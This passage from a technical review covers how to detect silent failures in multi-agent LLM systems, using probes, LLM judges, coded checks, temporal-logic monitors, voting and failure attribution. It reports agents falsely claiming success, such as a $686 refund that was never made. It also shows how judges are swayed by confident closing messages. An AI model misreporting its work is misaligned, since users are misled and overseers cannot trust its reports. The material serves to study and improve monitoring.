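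Probes can also reveal information that a model does not use in its own verdict. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), models judged whether proposed answers to planning problems were valid. Their stated judgements were right 50% of the time, while a probe on their activations was right 66% of the time. On one task the probe was right 88% of the time, and in 45% of the cases it was right while the model's stated judgement was wrong. A verifier that approves a wrong result may therefore have activations that indicate the error. The invoice runs, which were identical in calls, tokens and duration, could differ in these activations. However, the probe misjudged about one answer in three on average.

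Dubey accepts that activations, when available, are better than external signals, but designed the monitor for developers who can't access activations.

Developers who do have access need a new reference after changing the agent, and SILENT-Bench's reference did not transfer cleanly between domains. A reference may need only a few runs. In the smaller set, activations kept an AUROC above 0.8 with as few as five trusted runs. Getting successful runs can be harder, and on the airline tasks several other models succeeded too rarely to provide a usable reference. Naagarajan and Streif have not tested the method on long multi-agent workflows, where agents may run on different models and each model would need its own reference.

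## Can a language model judge whether the task was done?

An LLM judge is a language model that reads a run and classifies it as a success or a failure. It doesn't need a collection of normal runs, and it can compare the result with the request. In the invoice example, a judge could add up the three amounts and find that 715 is wrong.

But the judge's evidence can be wrong. If the first agent misread the invoice for 240 as 230, and the transcript contains only that reading, the amounts in the transcript add up to 715 and a judge that checks the sum will approve the total. Published results on judges range from close agreement with human experts to no better than chance. Much of the difference comes from what the judge had to decide and what it could see.

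### What a judge can see

Advani describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has changed a reservation and refunded $686, when the database has no record of this. A judge could receive different amounts of evidence about such a run:

- **The transcript.** The judge can look for a refund call and read the tool's reply, but it cannot look up the reservation afterwards.
- **A reference**, such as the correct answer or a list of the changes the task requires. The judge can compare the run with it, but somebody has to write it first. Benchmarks come with references, while requests from real customers usually don't.
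- **Tools.** The judge can open the reservation and payment records itself. It still has to work out which records matter and what they should contain.

### MAST's automatic annotator

Cemri and colleagues used o1 as a judge to label MAST-Data. They gave it each trace with the definitions of the 14 failure modes and asked which modes occurred. The model agreed with the human experts much more often when the prompt also contained examples from human-labelled traces.

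| Prompt | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Definitions and examples | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The accuracy of 94% is less impressive than it seems, because most traces lack most of the modes. Let b be the share of decisions in which the experts marked a mode as present, R the recall and P the precision. The annotator makes an error when it misses a label or adds a wrong one, so

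1 − accuracy = b × [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

For the prompt with examples, this gives 0.06 = b × 0.38, so b is about 0.16. An annotator that never marked a failure would have an accuracy of 84% but a kappa of 0, so kappa is the better summary here. Even with examples, o1 missed almost a quarter of the failures that the experts marked, and about one in six of the failures it marked was wrong.

Labelling a trace cost $1.80 on average. The cost depended on trace length and ranged from $0.37 for AppWorld to $4.14 for OpenManus, a general-purpose multi-agent framework.

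### Agreement on individual failure modes

Cemri and colleagues report the annotator's agreement for all 14 modes together, which could hide poor results on verification. Their experts labelled 21 traces in the agreement studies, so the validation set had at most 294 decisions (21 × 14), of which about 46 would be positive. If verification failures were as common there as in MAST-Data, about 11 of the 46 would be verification failures. A recall of 0.77 means that o1 missed about 11 positive labels in total, so it could have missed every verification failure and still had the same recall. That is unlikely, but the sample is too small to rule out a serious weakness. Cemri and colleagues also warn that an automatic annotator may confuse modes with similar symptoms, since the correlation between some modes is as high as 0.63.

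Agreement can vary widely between categories. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to sort 30,000 answers from compressed language models into types of reasoning failure. Two people who applied the same categories agreed with a kappa of 0.906. Two passes by LLM judges over 600 answers agreed on 71.3% overall. They agreed on 90.3% of answers without a failure, but on 0% of answers in which a single early error carried through unnoticed to the end. The 0% figure rests on few cases, because the four largest categories make up 540 of the 600 answers. The study covers answers from single models rather than multi-agent traces, but poor verification lets through the same kind of unnoticed early error.

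*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) cautions against applying reliability figures from other tasks. Much of the evidence for LLM judges comes from tests in which the judge picks the better of two responses. A judge that does well on those tests may still be unable to name the cause of a failure in a single transcript. Low agreement between a judge and one person may mean that the judge is poor or that the category is unclear, and a second person is needed to tell which.

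The same paper notes that two raters can disagree about which items contain a failure and still report similar overall rates. MAST's percentages could therefore be roughly right even if many individual labels are wrong. Roughly correct percentages are enough for a study of how systems fail, but a monitor has to judge individual runs correctly.

### Verdicts on an outcome the transcript may not show

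A judge using MAST's definitions looks for behaviour recorded in the trace, such as a repeated step or a skipped test. Judging is harder on SILENT-Bench because success depends on the final state of the company's database, which the judge has to infer from the conversation.

Naagarajan and Streif asked the open model Mistral-24B to judge whether each run had completed its task, with no examples in the prompt. It labeled 99% of the runs as failures. Since 596 of the 660 runs had failed, a judge that always answered "failure" would be right 90% of the time but useless as a monitor.

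For a fairer test, the researchers ranked the runs by the probability that the model assigned to its verdict. The AUROC was 0.433 overall (95% confidence interval 0.358 to 0.501), 0.417 on airline runs and 0.521 on retail runs. Naagarajan and Streif note that a successful run can end in the same polite handover to a human as an abandoned one, so the ending is a poor guide to whether the task was done. The test used only one mid-sized model with one prompt, so it is weak evidence about judges in general.

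Dubey tested a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge on 161 labelled prompts. It detected 54.8% of the failures (95% confidence interval 44% to 65%), with a false positive rate of 5.2%. The judge caught every case of goal drift but only 18% of context corruption, in which the agent receives damaged or misleading material. Goal drift is visible when the agent's actions are compared with the task, but a false document may look correct to a judge that has nothing to compare it with. LumiMAS's GPT-4o judge also had uneven results, performing well on bias and poorly on hallucination.

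On the same collection of runs, Dubey's monitor caught all the context corruption, although it missed most such failures on several other collections. Adding the judge as a second layer could therefore increase detections, but by less than Dubey had expected. The original plan assumed the judge would catch 90% of failures with a 2% false positive rate. With the measured rates, the estimated share of detections that the layered system recovered fell from 82% to 43%.

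### False success on tau2-bench

Advani ran a broader test with five judges on a sample of the tau2-bench runs. The sample had roughly 95 false successes, 105 genuine successes and 105 honest failures, in which the agent admitted it could not finish or handed the customer over. Each judge decided whether the agent had completed the task and gave a confidence level.

The judges worked under five conditions. In three of them, they read the full transcript, the transcript without its final message, or only the customer's requests and the tool outputs. In the other two, the prompt included either a checklist of five completion criteria or an instruction to go through the conversation turn by turn. Three judges also received the benchmark's task specification, which the agents never saw. The table shows each judge's AUROC, which measures how well it ranked false successes above genuine ones.

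| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| No final message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| Requests and tool outputs | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
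| With specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | Not tested | Not tested |

None of the 28 combinations exceeds 0.65. Each comparison has about 200 runs, so every figure is uncertain by roughly 0.08 in either direction. Most of the figures are therefore compatible with chance, and few of the differences between prompts are meaningful.

The result with the specification is the most surprising. The specification states what the task required, and the transcript contains the calls the agent made, so a judge with both could often find a missing refund by comparing them. Sonnet still scored only 0.632. Advani concludes that the judges have the information they need but fail to use it, which seems fair for these models. However, most of them were weaker than the agents they assessed, so the table may understate what the best judges of late 2026 can do.

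### Why judges believe the agent

Advani's explanation is that judges take a confident closing message as evidence of completion. To test this, Advani compared false successes with honest failures. Three judges gave the honest failures higher failure scores, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. AUROCs for ranking false successes above honest failures were between 0.18 and 0.30 in all 25 combinations without the specification. The effect remained when Advani removed explicit admissions of failure from the honest runs.

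The test shows that these judges rate a run as less likely to have failed when the agent claims success. Advani overstates this result by describing the judges as "systematically anti-correlated with truth". Both groups of runs failed, so a perfect judge would rate every run as a certain failure, and its AUROC would be 0.5.

The same problem affects the AppWorld result, in which the best judge scored only 0.537. That test set contained 100 false successes and 100 honest failures, but no successful runs. A judge that correctly called all 200 runs failures with equal confidence would have scored 0.5, so the result does not show that judges cannot detect failures in AppWorld.

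The AppWorld judges read only the sequence of calls, and one prompt included the hint that calls which only read data cannot complete a task that requires a change. The hint raised GPT-4o's score from 0.394 to 0.537 but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's from 0.505 to 0.384. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.368 without the hint or the task, 0.289 with the task, and 0.274 with the hint. Advani suggests that judges treat a long and complex sequence of calls as a sign of completion.

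More reasoning does not necessarily help an agent assess its own work either. Agents falsely claimed success in 13% to 79% of their tau2-bench failures. The rate was lowest for GPT-5.2 and highest for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. Advani found that Qwen explained in its reasoning why the requested action should have worked but did not check whether it had.

Advani's word-based classifier did far better than the best judge. When each could flag 10% of the runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the judge caught 13%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the published precision values imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs but nearly half of the judge's. However, the classifier also had a lower false positive rate at these catch rates, wrongly flagging about 5% of the genuine successes compared with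 about 8% for the judge.

Confident wording can mislead the classifier too. When Advani rewrote the closing messages of honest failures in a confident style, both classifiers and judges changed their verdicts in roughly 20% to 25% of cases. Combining the classifier with a judge raised the AUROC only slightly, from 0.834 for the classifier alone to 0.855.

### Judges with a reference answer

A reference answer makes it easier to judge whether the task was done. In *MAESTRO*, three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B) received the system's final response, the correct answer and the same definitions of failure types. They often agreed on whether a run was broadly right or wrong, but disagreed about the type of failure.

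In one run, the system returned an apology stating that its tools could not determine which country a member of an Indian state legislature came from. GPT-OSS-120B classified this as an empty answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified it as a wrong fact. *MAESTRO* estimates that about 75% of failures are silent, and its figures imply that wrong facts count as silent while empty answers count as explicit. A different judge could therefore change the estimate for the same runs.

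Even when given the correct answer, the judges struggled to identify crashes and timeouts because they had no record of how the run had executed. *MAESTRO* describes a system stuck in a review loop that repeatedly generated the correct answer but never delivered a final result. A judge that finds the answer in the history may mark this run as a success. A simple timer would reveal the failure, so performance data is still useful alongside a judge.

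### Judges with tools and newer judges

*AJ-Bench* (2026) compares ordinary LLM judges with agents that can use tools and inspect the environment where the run took place. In one example, the agent looks up a release date before deciding whether an answer is right. Access to tools and the environment raised F1 by a substantial 0.13 on average. The gain may be smaller on other tasks, because the benchmark deliberately uses tasks that require evidence from outside the transcript.

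The tools also have to let the judge check the fact in question. LumiMAS's judge still raised many false alarms on the Instagram runs when it could search the web. A web search also can't show whether an airline has paid a refund. To check that, the judge needs access to the airline's records and must know what they should contain.

Evidence on newer judges comes mainly from using them to label traces. *MASIF* used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label implicit failures in 1,828 multi-agent traces. Two people then checked 45 of the traces and, in 11 of them, found a total of 21 failures that the model had missed. Only five of the 21 appeared in both people's independent reviews, so such failures are hard for human readers to find too.

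Sowietzki and colleagues report 87.5% exact agreement on the primary MAST failure mode, a good result for a choice among 14 modes. But their judge labelled only runs that had already failed the benchmark's test, so the result doesn't measure how well it can detect whether a failure occurred. Neither study repeats Advani's test with a stronger model.

Results on Tau2-bench suggest that access to the outcome may matter. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records, and false successes make up 45% and 47% of failures. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can independently check the state of the phone, and the share is 3%. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on 15 false successes in a single domain, which may differ from the others in many ways.

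## What do explicit checks of completeness and validity catch?

A deterministic check is ordinary code that tests a stated requirement, such as whether a total matches the amounts behind it. It doesn't need a set of normal runs or an alarm threshold, and a confident closing message doesn't affect its result as it does an LLM judge's. On tasks with simple, known requirements, Dubey's checks caught over 90% of failed runs without a false alarm. Checks that a language model writes are less reliable, and code can test only a small part of a report or other open-ended text.

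### Five checks in ordinary code

Dubey uses five checks alongside the statistical monitor.

| Check | Input | Raises an alarm if |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The run's last step | The step is empty or contains only a tool call |
| Required-call coverage | The calls the task requires and the calls in the trace | A required call is missing |
| Recomputed total | The tool results the run received and the total it stated | The stated total differs from the recomputed one |
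| Tool contract | A tool result and the forms that this tool's results can take | The result has none of these forms |
| Figure tracing | Each amount of money the agent states and the tool results so far | The amount is neither in the results nor an arithmetic combination of them |

In the invoice example, the check adds the tool results of 240, 310 and 175 to get a total of 725. It passes run A, whose answer is 725, and raises an alarm for run B, whose answer is 715, although both runs have the same calls, tokens and duration.

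Other invented faults in the same task show why one check is not enough.

| Fault | Stated total | Checks that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads only the first two invoices | 550 | Coverage |
| The tool returns an error page instead of the third invoice | 550 | Tool contract |
| The agent adds a delivery fee of 40 that no invoice mentions | 765 | Recomputed total, figure tracing |
| The run stops while reading the invoices | None | Completion, coverage |
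| The tool reports 230 for the first invoice instead of 240 | 715 | None |

When the agent skips an invoice, 550 is the correct sum of the remaining amounts, so recomputing the total doesn't reveal the error. In the last row, every later step is consistent with the false amount, so only a comparison with the original invoice would reveal the error.

### Results on the same runs

Dubey applied the checks and the monitor to the same runs. The agents ran at a low sampling temperature, as in normal service, and at a high one.

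| Runs | Caught without coverage check | Caught with coverage check | False positives | Caught by monitor | Monitor's false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature (0.2) | 60% | 96% | 0 of 63 | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |
| High temperature (0.9) | 65% | 96% | 0 of 38 | 40% | 6 of 38 (16%) |
| Later test with frozen checks | 54% | 93% | 0 of 64 | Not reported | Not reported |

At the low temperature, the checks without coverage caught only slightly more failures than the monitor, but they raised no false alarms. Adding the coverage check raised the share of failures caught by 36 percentage points, so more than a third of the failed runs had left out a required call and still passed the other checks. Anomaly detectors often miss such omissions.

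Dubey wrote the checks after reading the failures in the low-temperature runs, so those results overstate how well the checks work. The later test is fairer because it used 120 runs on new tasks and left the checks unchanged. In that test, the checks caught all 36 arithmetic errors but only four of the eight runs with hallucinated figures. They caught 93% of the 56 failures overall, or 52, so the other four runs with hallucinated figures appear to be the only failures they missed.

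The same checks caught all 110 failures of a Llama 3.1 8B agent with no false alarms. But that agent succeeded only ten times, so the result is weak evidence about the false positive rate.

The completion check is a simple rule that found all seven silent aborts and raised no false alarms in the same 30 runs. The tool contract raised no false alarms in 1,825 healthy runs. It caught 46% of the runs with corrupted context and 44% of the loops, but no other type of injected failure. In 215 of the 218 runs it flagged, the alarm came within one step of the fault, whereas the monitor often needs several steps to accumulate evidence.

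Figure tracing is harder to assess because the agents rarely invented figures. When Dubey provoked them into doing so, tracing caught 6 of the 11 runs with invented inputs and flagged none of the 9 healthy runs. Recomputing the totals exposed all 26 fabrications in a wider set of provoked cases.

These results come from single agents, most of them small models, on tasks that suit the checks. Unlike many tasks, these require the agent to collect figures with tools and state a total, so a few lines of code can test most of what matters.

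### Repairing a flagged run

A failed check can also help the agent correct its work. Dubey returned each flagged run to the last step in which the agent had gathered facts and let it continue from there. Because a new attempt may succeed by luck, Dubey used a plain re-run as the control. The experiment covered 55 failed runs, with three repeats of each method.

| What the agent received | Runs recovered | p-value against plain re-run |
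|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (plain re-run) | 16% | Control |
| The name of the failed check | 45% | 0.0005 |
| A general instruction to check again | 36% | 0.035 |
| The check's finding, including values | 36% | 0.019 |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% | 0.17 |
| An adaptive policy | 21% | 0.61 |

With five methods tested against one control, a p-value should be below 0.01 to count as significant at the usual 5% level. Naming the failed check is the only method that meets this standard. Giving the agent the finding with values recovered no more runs than giving it only the name of the check, even though the finding contained the correct total in 26 of the 55 runs. The gain therefore doesn't seem to come from giving the agent the answer.

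Telling the system which check had failed allowed it to fix 25 runs, raising task success from 52% to 73% across all 120 runs with about one extra model call per run. The repair step broke no correct runs because the checks had not flagged any. A monitor that flags 17% of correct runs would send those for repair too, which might break some of them.

In a separate test of 25 runs with injected failures, repairs triggered by the monitor's alarms fixed only goal drift, in four of five runs. Loops were not fixed, but they were stopped after 10 steps instead of 30. A re-run cannot fix a broken tool, and Dubey's system passes tool-contract violations on for outside help without attempting a repair.

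### Changes to ChatDev's own checks

Developers can also build stronger checks into the workflow. Cemri and colleagues tried two changes to ChatDev, the simulated software company whose reviewers had approved the unusable chess program.

The first change was to the prompts that define the agents' roles. In some runs, the agent playing the chief product officer had ended its discussion with the chief executive before they had covered all the requirements. The new prompts allowed only the senior agent to end a discussion and told the verifiers to look for edge cases specific to the task.

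The second change replaced ChatDev's single pass through its phases with a loop. The run now ends only when the chief technology officer agent confirms that the program satisfies all reviews, or after a maximum number of rounds. Cemri and colleagues describe this as a check on the task's high-level objective.

| Configuration | Success on 32 programming tasks | Success on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
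| Original | 25.0% | 89.6% |
| New roles and prompts | 34.4% | 90.3% |
| New loop | 40.6% | 91.5% |

ChatDev completed 8 of the 32 programming tasks originally, 11 with the new roles and 13 with the loop, which are gains of 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points. With so few tasks, these differences could be due to chance. The gains on HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, were much smaller.

Cemri and colleagues also used their automatic annotator to label the runs with MAST before and after each change. They report that both changes reduced failures across the modes, the loop more than the prompts. The annotator makes enough errors that small differences in a single mode mean little. Both changes also altered how the agents work together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better verification.

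A verifier agent does not always help. The three-agent team that solved the lawn-mowing problem was tested in a similar experiment on 200 math problems, repeated six times. With GPT-4, the original two-agent system scored 84.75%. Adding verification instructions to its prompt raised this to 89.75%, but the team with a separate Verifier scored only 85.5%, which was not a statistically significant gain. With GPT-4o, each change raised the score from 84.25% to about 89%.

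### Checks that a planner writes

Writing checks by hand for every new request is impractical. Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, leave this to the agent that plans the work. Their system, VeriMAP, works as follows:

1. The planner divides the task into subtasks and defines a named, structured output for each.
2. For each subtask it writes checks, either as Python code or as instructions for an LLM judge.
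3. A cheaper model does the subtask, and a verifier runs the checks. One failed check is enough to reject the result.
4. The cheaper model gets up to three attempts, with the reasons for earlier failures.
5. If all three fail, the planner writes a new plan and the work starts again, for at most five rounds.

One problem from a mathematics olympiad shows how this can help. It asks whether there is a real number x that never solves the equation below, whatever the value of a:

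(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0

The executing model solved the equation for a, found that the denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −2, and gave both numbers as answers. Substituting x = 2 into the original equation gives 16 = 0, which is false for every a, so 2 is a correct answer. Substituting x = −2 gives 0 = 0, so −2 solves the equation for every a and is a wrong answer. A generic LLM verifier that was given only the previous step approved both numbers. VeriMAP's planner had passed the original equation to this step and written a Python check for it. The check caught the error, and the next attempt was correct.

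The table compares VeriMAP with a single GPT-4.1 agent and with a team that has a generic LLM verifier. In both teams, GPT-4.1 made the plan and GPT-4o mini carried it out.

| Test | Single GPT-4.1 agent | Team with generic verifier | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions about news articles) | 68.4% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 90.2% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programs) | 36.5% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
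| GSM8K (school math) | 91.8% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Olympiads (competition math) | 40.8% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

VeriMAP has the highest score on every test, but its lead over the single agent is sometimes tiny. The gain of 9.8 percentage points that Xu and colleagues claim on Olympiads matches their results with o3 as the planner (68.4% against 58.6%), but the gain with GPT-4.1 is 0.4 points.

The specific checks seem to give the planner better information for a second try. Allowing new plans raised VeriMAP's score on BigCodeBench-Hard from 31.1% to 40.5%, while the team with a generic verifier stayed at 28.4%.

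### Wrong results that pass, and right ones that fail

Python checks always return the same verdict on the same output, but the planner can still test for the wrong thing. Xu and colleagues report how often this happened and call a wrong result that passes a "false positive", although for a failure monitor that term means a correct result flagged as a failure.

BigCodeBench-Hard has 74 test tasks, so the percentages can be converted to numbers of programs. The generic verifier approved all 53 of its team's wrong programs. VeriMAP's checks approved only 17 of 44 wrong programs, but they also rejected 16 of the 30 correct ones, which would be false alarms if the checks were used for anomaly detection.

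On math, the checks rarely rejected a correct answer, but they let most of the remaining errors through. VeriMAP answered 58.8% of Olympiads tasks wrongly, and nearly all of those wrong answers had passed the checks (55.4% of all tasks). On GSM8K, both figures are 6.4%.

VeriMAP retries results that fail its math checks, so many errors disappear before the final answer, and those that remain are mostly ones the checks cannot detect. A passed check is still not proof that the answer is right, especially when a model wrote the check. A weaker planner may write worse checks, and a planner that misunderstands the task can build the same mistake into both the instructions and the check.

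### Rules about required steps

Some requirements concern the order of events, such as a test after every edit or a person's approval before every payment. Temporal logic can express such rules exactly. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and verify agents' behaviour, it is the dominant language for this purpose.

Fang (2026), in *AgentVerify*, uses linear temporal logic, in which □ means "at every point in the run" and ◇ means "now or at some later point". The rule that a test must follow every edit becomes

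□(edit → ◇ test)

A run with the events edit, test, edit, finish violates this rule, because no test follows the second edit.

During a run, a test that is missing may still run later, so AgentVerify's live monitor handles rules with a deadline. When an edit occurs, the monitor records that a test is due within a set number of steps. It removes this entry if the test runs in time and raises an alarm if it doesn't. After the run, a second component builds an automaton, a simple abstract machine, that accepts only sequences that violate the rule. If the recorded run contains such a sequence, the component returns it as a counterexample.

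Fang provides 23 rule templates for memory, tool calls, calls to outside services and contact with people. The analysis after the run reached the right verdict in 13 of 15 synthetic scenarios (86.67%), compared with 12 (80%) for a check against one overall contract and 7 (46.67%) for a monitor without temporal logic. The lead over the contract check is a single scenario, and the paper is an unreviewed preprint by one author.

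Classical model checking examines every run that a system could produce, but when AgentVerify builds its model from a recorded trace, it examines only that trace. The randomness of language models makes the classical approach harder, so *Toward Safe LLM Agents* also describes probabilistic rules, such as requiring a property to hold with a probability of at least 99%.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which prevents violations by restricting what the agent can generate. The paper reports that agents using Agent-C obeyed all the stated rules on several benchmarks. But an agent can obey a rule that requires a test and still run a poor test, as the reviews of ChatDev's chess program showed.

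### Agreement among repeated runs

If nobody can write a check, a system can do the same work several times and compare the answers. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, divide a task into small steps, give each step to several models, group answers with similar meanings and choose the largest group. If each of n models errs independently with probability p, and n is odd, the probability that most of them are wrong is

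P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k models out of n. With p = 5% and five models, the majority is wrong only if three or more models are wrong, so P is about 0.12%. Patel and colleagues at the agent company Lyzr add more models when the vote is close, and report 3.4 errors per million steps with up to 13 models.

The formula assumes independent errors, and Patel and colleagues also assume that models rarely converge on the same wrong answer. A shared source of error breaks both assumptions. Suppose 1% of invoices have a layout that every model misreads, the models otherwise err independently, and each model's total error rate is still 5%. Five models then choose the wrong answer about 1.06% of the time, roughly nine times as often as the formula predicts. Adding more models cannot bring this below 1%, because all of them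 misread the same invoices.

Disagreement is also an imperfect alarm, since the consistency checks that Solomon and colleagues tried flagged nearly half of the good runs.

### What a check needs from outside the run

Every check depends on a correct statement of the requirement. The coverage check caught so many omissions because someone had listed the necessary calls. For a new request, a developer or a model must first work out that list, and if the list leaves out a necessary call, the check will pass runs that omit that call. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* shows that language models can help by turning written policies into formal rules, but someone still has to confirm that the rules match the policies.

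Checking against a complete requirement does not catch errors in the data, such as when a tool reports the invoice as 230 instead of 240. Finding such an error requires an outside reference, such as the original invoice or an independent record of the payment.

Sometimes the system itself can check the reference before it acts. In the flight-booking example, the agent read the trip date, but the traveller changed it before the agent booked. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* tests a database method that rejects an agent's work if the shared data have changed since the agent read them. This added about 8% to token use on one task. Locking the data while an agent works also prevents the error, but it multiplied costs by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both methods keep the booking consistent with the stored date, but neither can detect that the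 traveller entered the wrong date.

Open-ended outputs are harder to check because code can't easily test much of what they require. A program can count the days in a seven-day travel guide and confirm that its links open, but it can't easily determine whether the advice is sensible. VeriMAP's planner wrote an average of 14 Python checks per task for BigCodeBench-Hard, but only one for every four questions on MultiHopRAG. For MultiHopRAG, it relied on more than seven natural-language checks per question, which require an LLM judge.

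More specific instructions for that judge did not reliably help. With o3 as the planner, VeriMAP scored 55.8% on MultiHopRAG, while the team with a generic verifier scored 65.8%. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, VeriMAP scored 64.6% and the generic-verifier team scored 79.0%. A single Claude Sonnet 4 agent without a planner or verifier scored 84.4%.

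## Can a monitor find where an undetected error began?

A failed check can show that a total is wrong without showing which agent got it wrong. Failure attribution is the search for the responsible agent or step. Most methods start with a run that has already failed and look for the decisive error, the earliest action whose correction would have led to success. On the main benchmark, the best recent system finds the right step in about half of the runs in one part and less than a third in the other. Missed checks fit this definition poorly because another agent has usually made an error before the check.

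### Errors with two origins or none

In the invoice example, the second agent reports 715 instead of 725, and the verifier approves it. Correcting the addition would save the run, but so might having the verifier send the sum back, if the second agent then got it right. The addition is the decisive error because it comes first. A perfectly accurate attribution method would therefore name the second agent and not the verifier, even if the verifier is easier to improve.

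Sometimes no single correction is enough. Suppose the first agent reads 310 as 300, and the second agent makes a slip that lowers the total by another 50, so the team reports 665 instead of 725. Correcting only the slip gives 715, and correcting only the misreading gives 675. For such cases, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the step whose correction reduces the failure most. Here that is the slip, although the misreading came earlier. The definition works for a total that can be more or less wrong, but it is harder to apply when a run either passes or fails.

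An agent may fail by omission without taking any wrong action. In SILENT-Bench, an airline agent handed over a customer without changing the reservation. It could have made the change at any point before the handover, so no single step made the failure unavoidable.

### Who&When and its labels

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 failed multi-agent runs, 126 from algorithm-generated systems and 58 from hand-designed ones. Annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. In the original experiments, the best method found the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. Wang and colleagues cite a step accuracy of about 15% for runs of ten steps and almost zero for runs of nearly 100 steps.

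Results have improved a lot since then. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports step accuracy of 55.2% on the algorithm-generated systems and 29.3% on the hand-crafted ones, using Claude Opus 5 without access to the correct answer. Much of the progress comes from better models. Opus 5 with a plain step-by-step prompt reached 42.4% and 25.9%. On the hand-crafted systems, the new method therefore found the right step in only two more of the 58 runs.

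The labels are uncertain. The definition depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted correctly, but *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out that the annotators decided this by reading logs. Some labels also overlook the immediate cause of the failure. The content-filter crash described earlier occurred in 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. In the 25 of those that ended with the script's own answer, the annotators blamed the orchestrator four times and another agent, usually the one that browses the web, 21 times. An agent may have made a mistake before the crash, but correcting it would not necessarily have saved the run.

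### Runs with injected errors

*Who&When Pro* (2026) gets more certain labels by creating the errors. It replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, injects an error there and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps only runs that the injected error causes to fail. The dataset contains 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks and covers 18 error modes, including verification and coordination failures.

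This selection removes runs that recover because a verifier catches the injected error. If a run with a wrong calculation remains in the data, any later verifier failed to stop the error, but the label marks only the calculation, not the missed check.

Injection can also make the faulty step too easy to recognise. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested language models on 311 runs of ALFAgent, a text-game agent in Who&When Pro. GPT-4.1 found the right step in 58.8% of the runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. A simple word-based classifier that scored each step separately found it every time. In one run, the agent declares a book ready to be placed, although an earlier step recorded that the book was not there. A reader would have to compare the two steps to see the mistake, but the classifier could identify the faulty step from its wording alone.

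ALFAgent's written reasoning also stops after the injected error in all but one run. Small models that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on the labels scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. Models without this training lost at most 9 points.

The results differ for failures that nobody injected. In AFTraj, the dataset released with AgentForesight, 55 of the 163 test failures arose naturally. GPT-4.1 identified the first faulty turn in 54.5% of these, and a similar word-based classifier did so in 20%. On the injected failures, the classifier scored 65.7% and GPT-4.1 scored 48.1%. A developer who chooses an attribution method by its score on injected errors could therefore choose one that does worse on natural failures.

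### VerifyMAS and DCFA

*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) looks for errors first and then for the agents responsible, whereas many methods start with a suspicious agent and then determine what it did wrong. It states each known type of error as a hypothesis, such as "an agent deviated from the specified task requirements". A language model reads the whole run and classifies each hypothesis as supported, contradicted or unresolved. The model then identifies the responsible agents only for supported hypotheses. With 14 error types and four agents, it tests 14 hypotheses instead of choosing among 56 combinations of agent and error.

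VerifyMAS suits missed checks better than a search for one decisive step, because it can return several results. In the invoice example, it could name the second agent for the wrong sum and the verifier for the wrong approval. Qiao and colleagues report gains over earlier methods on Who&When and on Aegis, a benchmark that tests whether a method can find all the faulty agents in a conversation. They say methods that look for the agent first do poorly on errors visible only across several agents' messages, and even worse on errors that require evidence from both a single agent's log and the whole run. However, VerifyMAS does not identify the step where an error occurred, and its model still has to detect that the approval was wrong.

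Scores on Aegis also need careful interpretation. Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent in every conversation gives a micro-F1 of 49.2%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When they required exactly the right set of agents, blaming everyone scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. Qiao and colleagues use a measure that pairs each agent with an error type, so blaming everyone should help less.

DCFA tries to trace a failure to a single step. It first lists small deviations, such as an incomplete search, and draws a graph of how steps depend on each other. An edge connects one step to a later one only if the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. A language model then uses the graph to propose a decisive error. Finally, DCFA examines the neighbouring steps. For each one, it corrects the run up to that step, leaves the rest unchanged, and estimates the new outcome.

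Wang and colleagues report that DCFA raised step accuracy on Who&When by up to 8.27% over the best earlier methods. However, the language model only predicts how the corrected runs would go, and no agent carries them out. DCFA also receives the correct answer to the task, which an operator usually doesn't have when a failure is silent.

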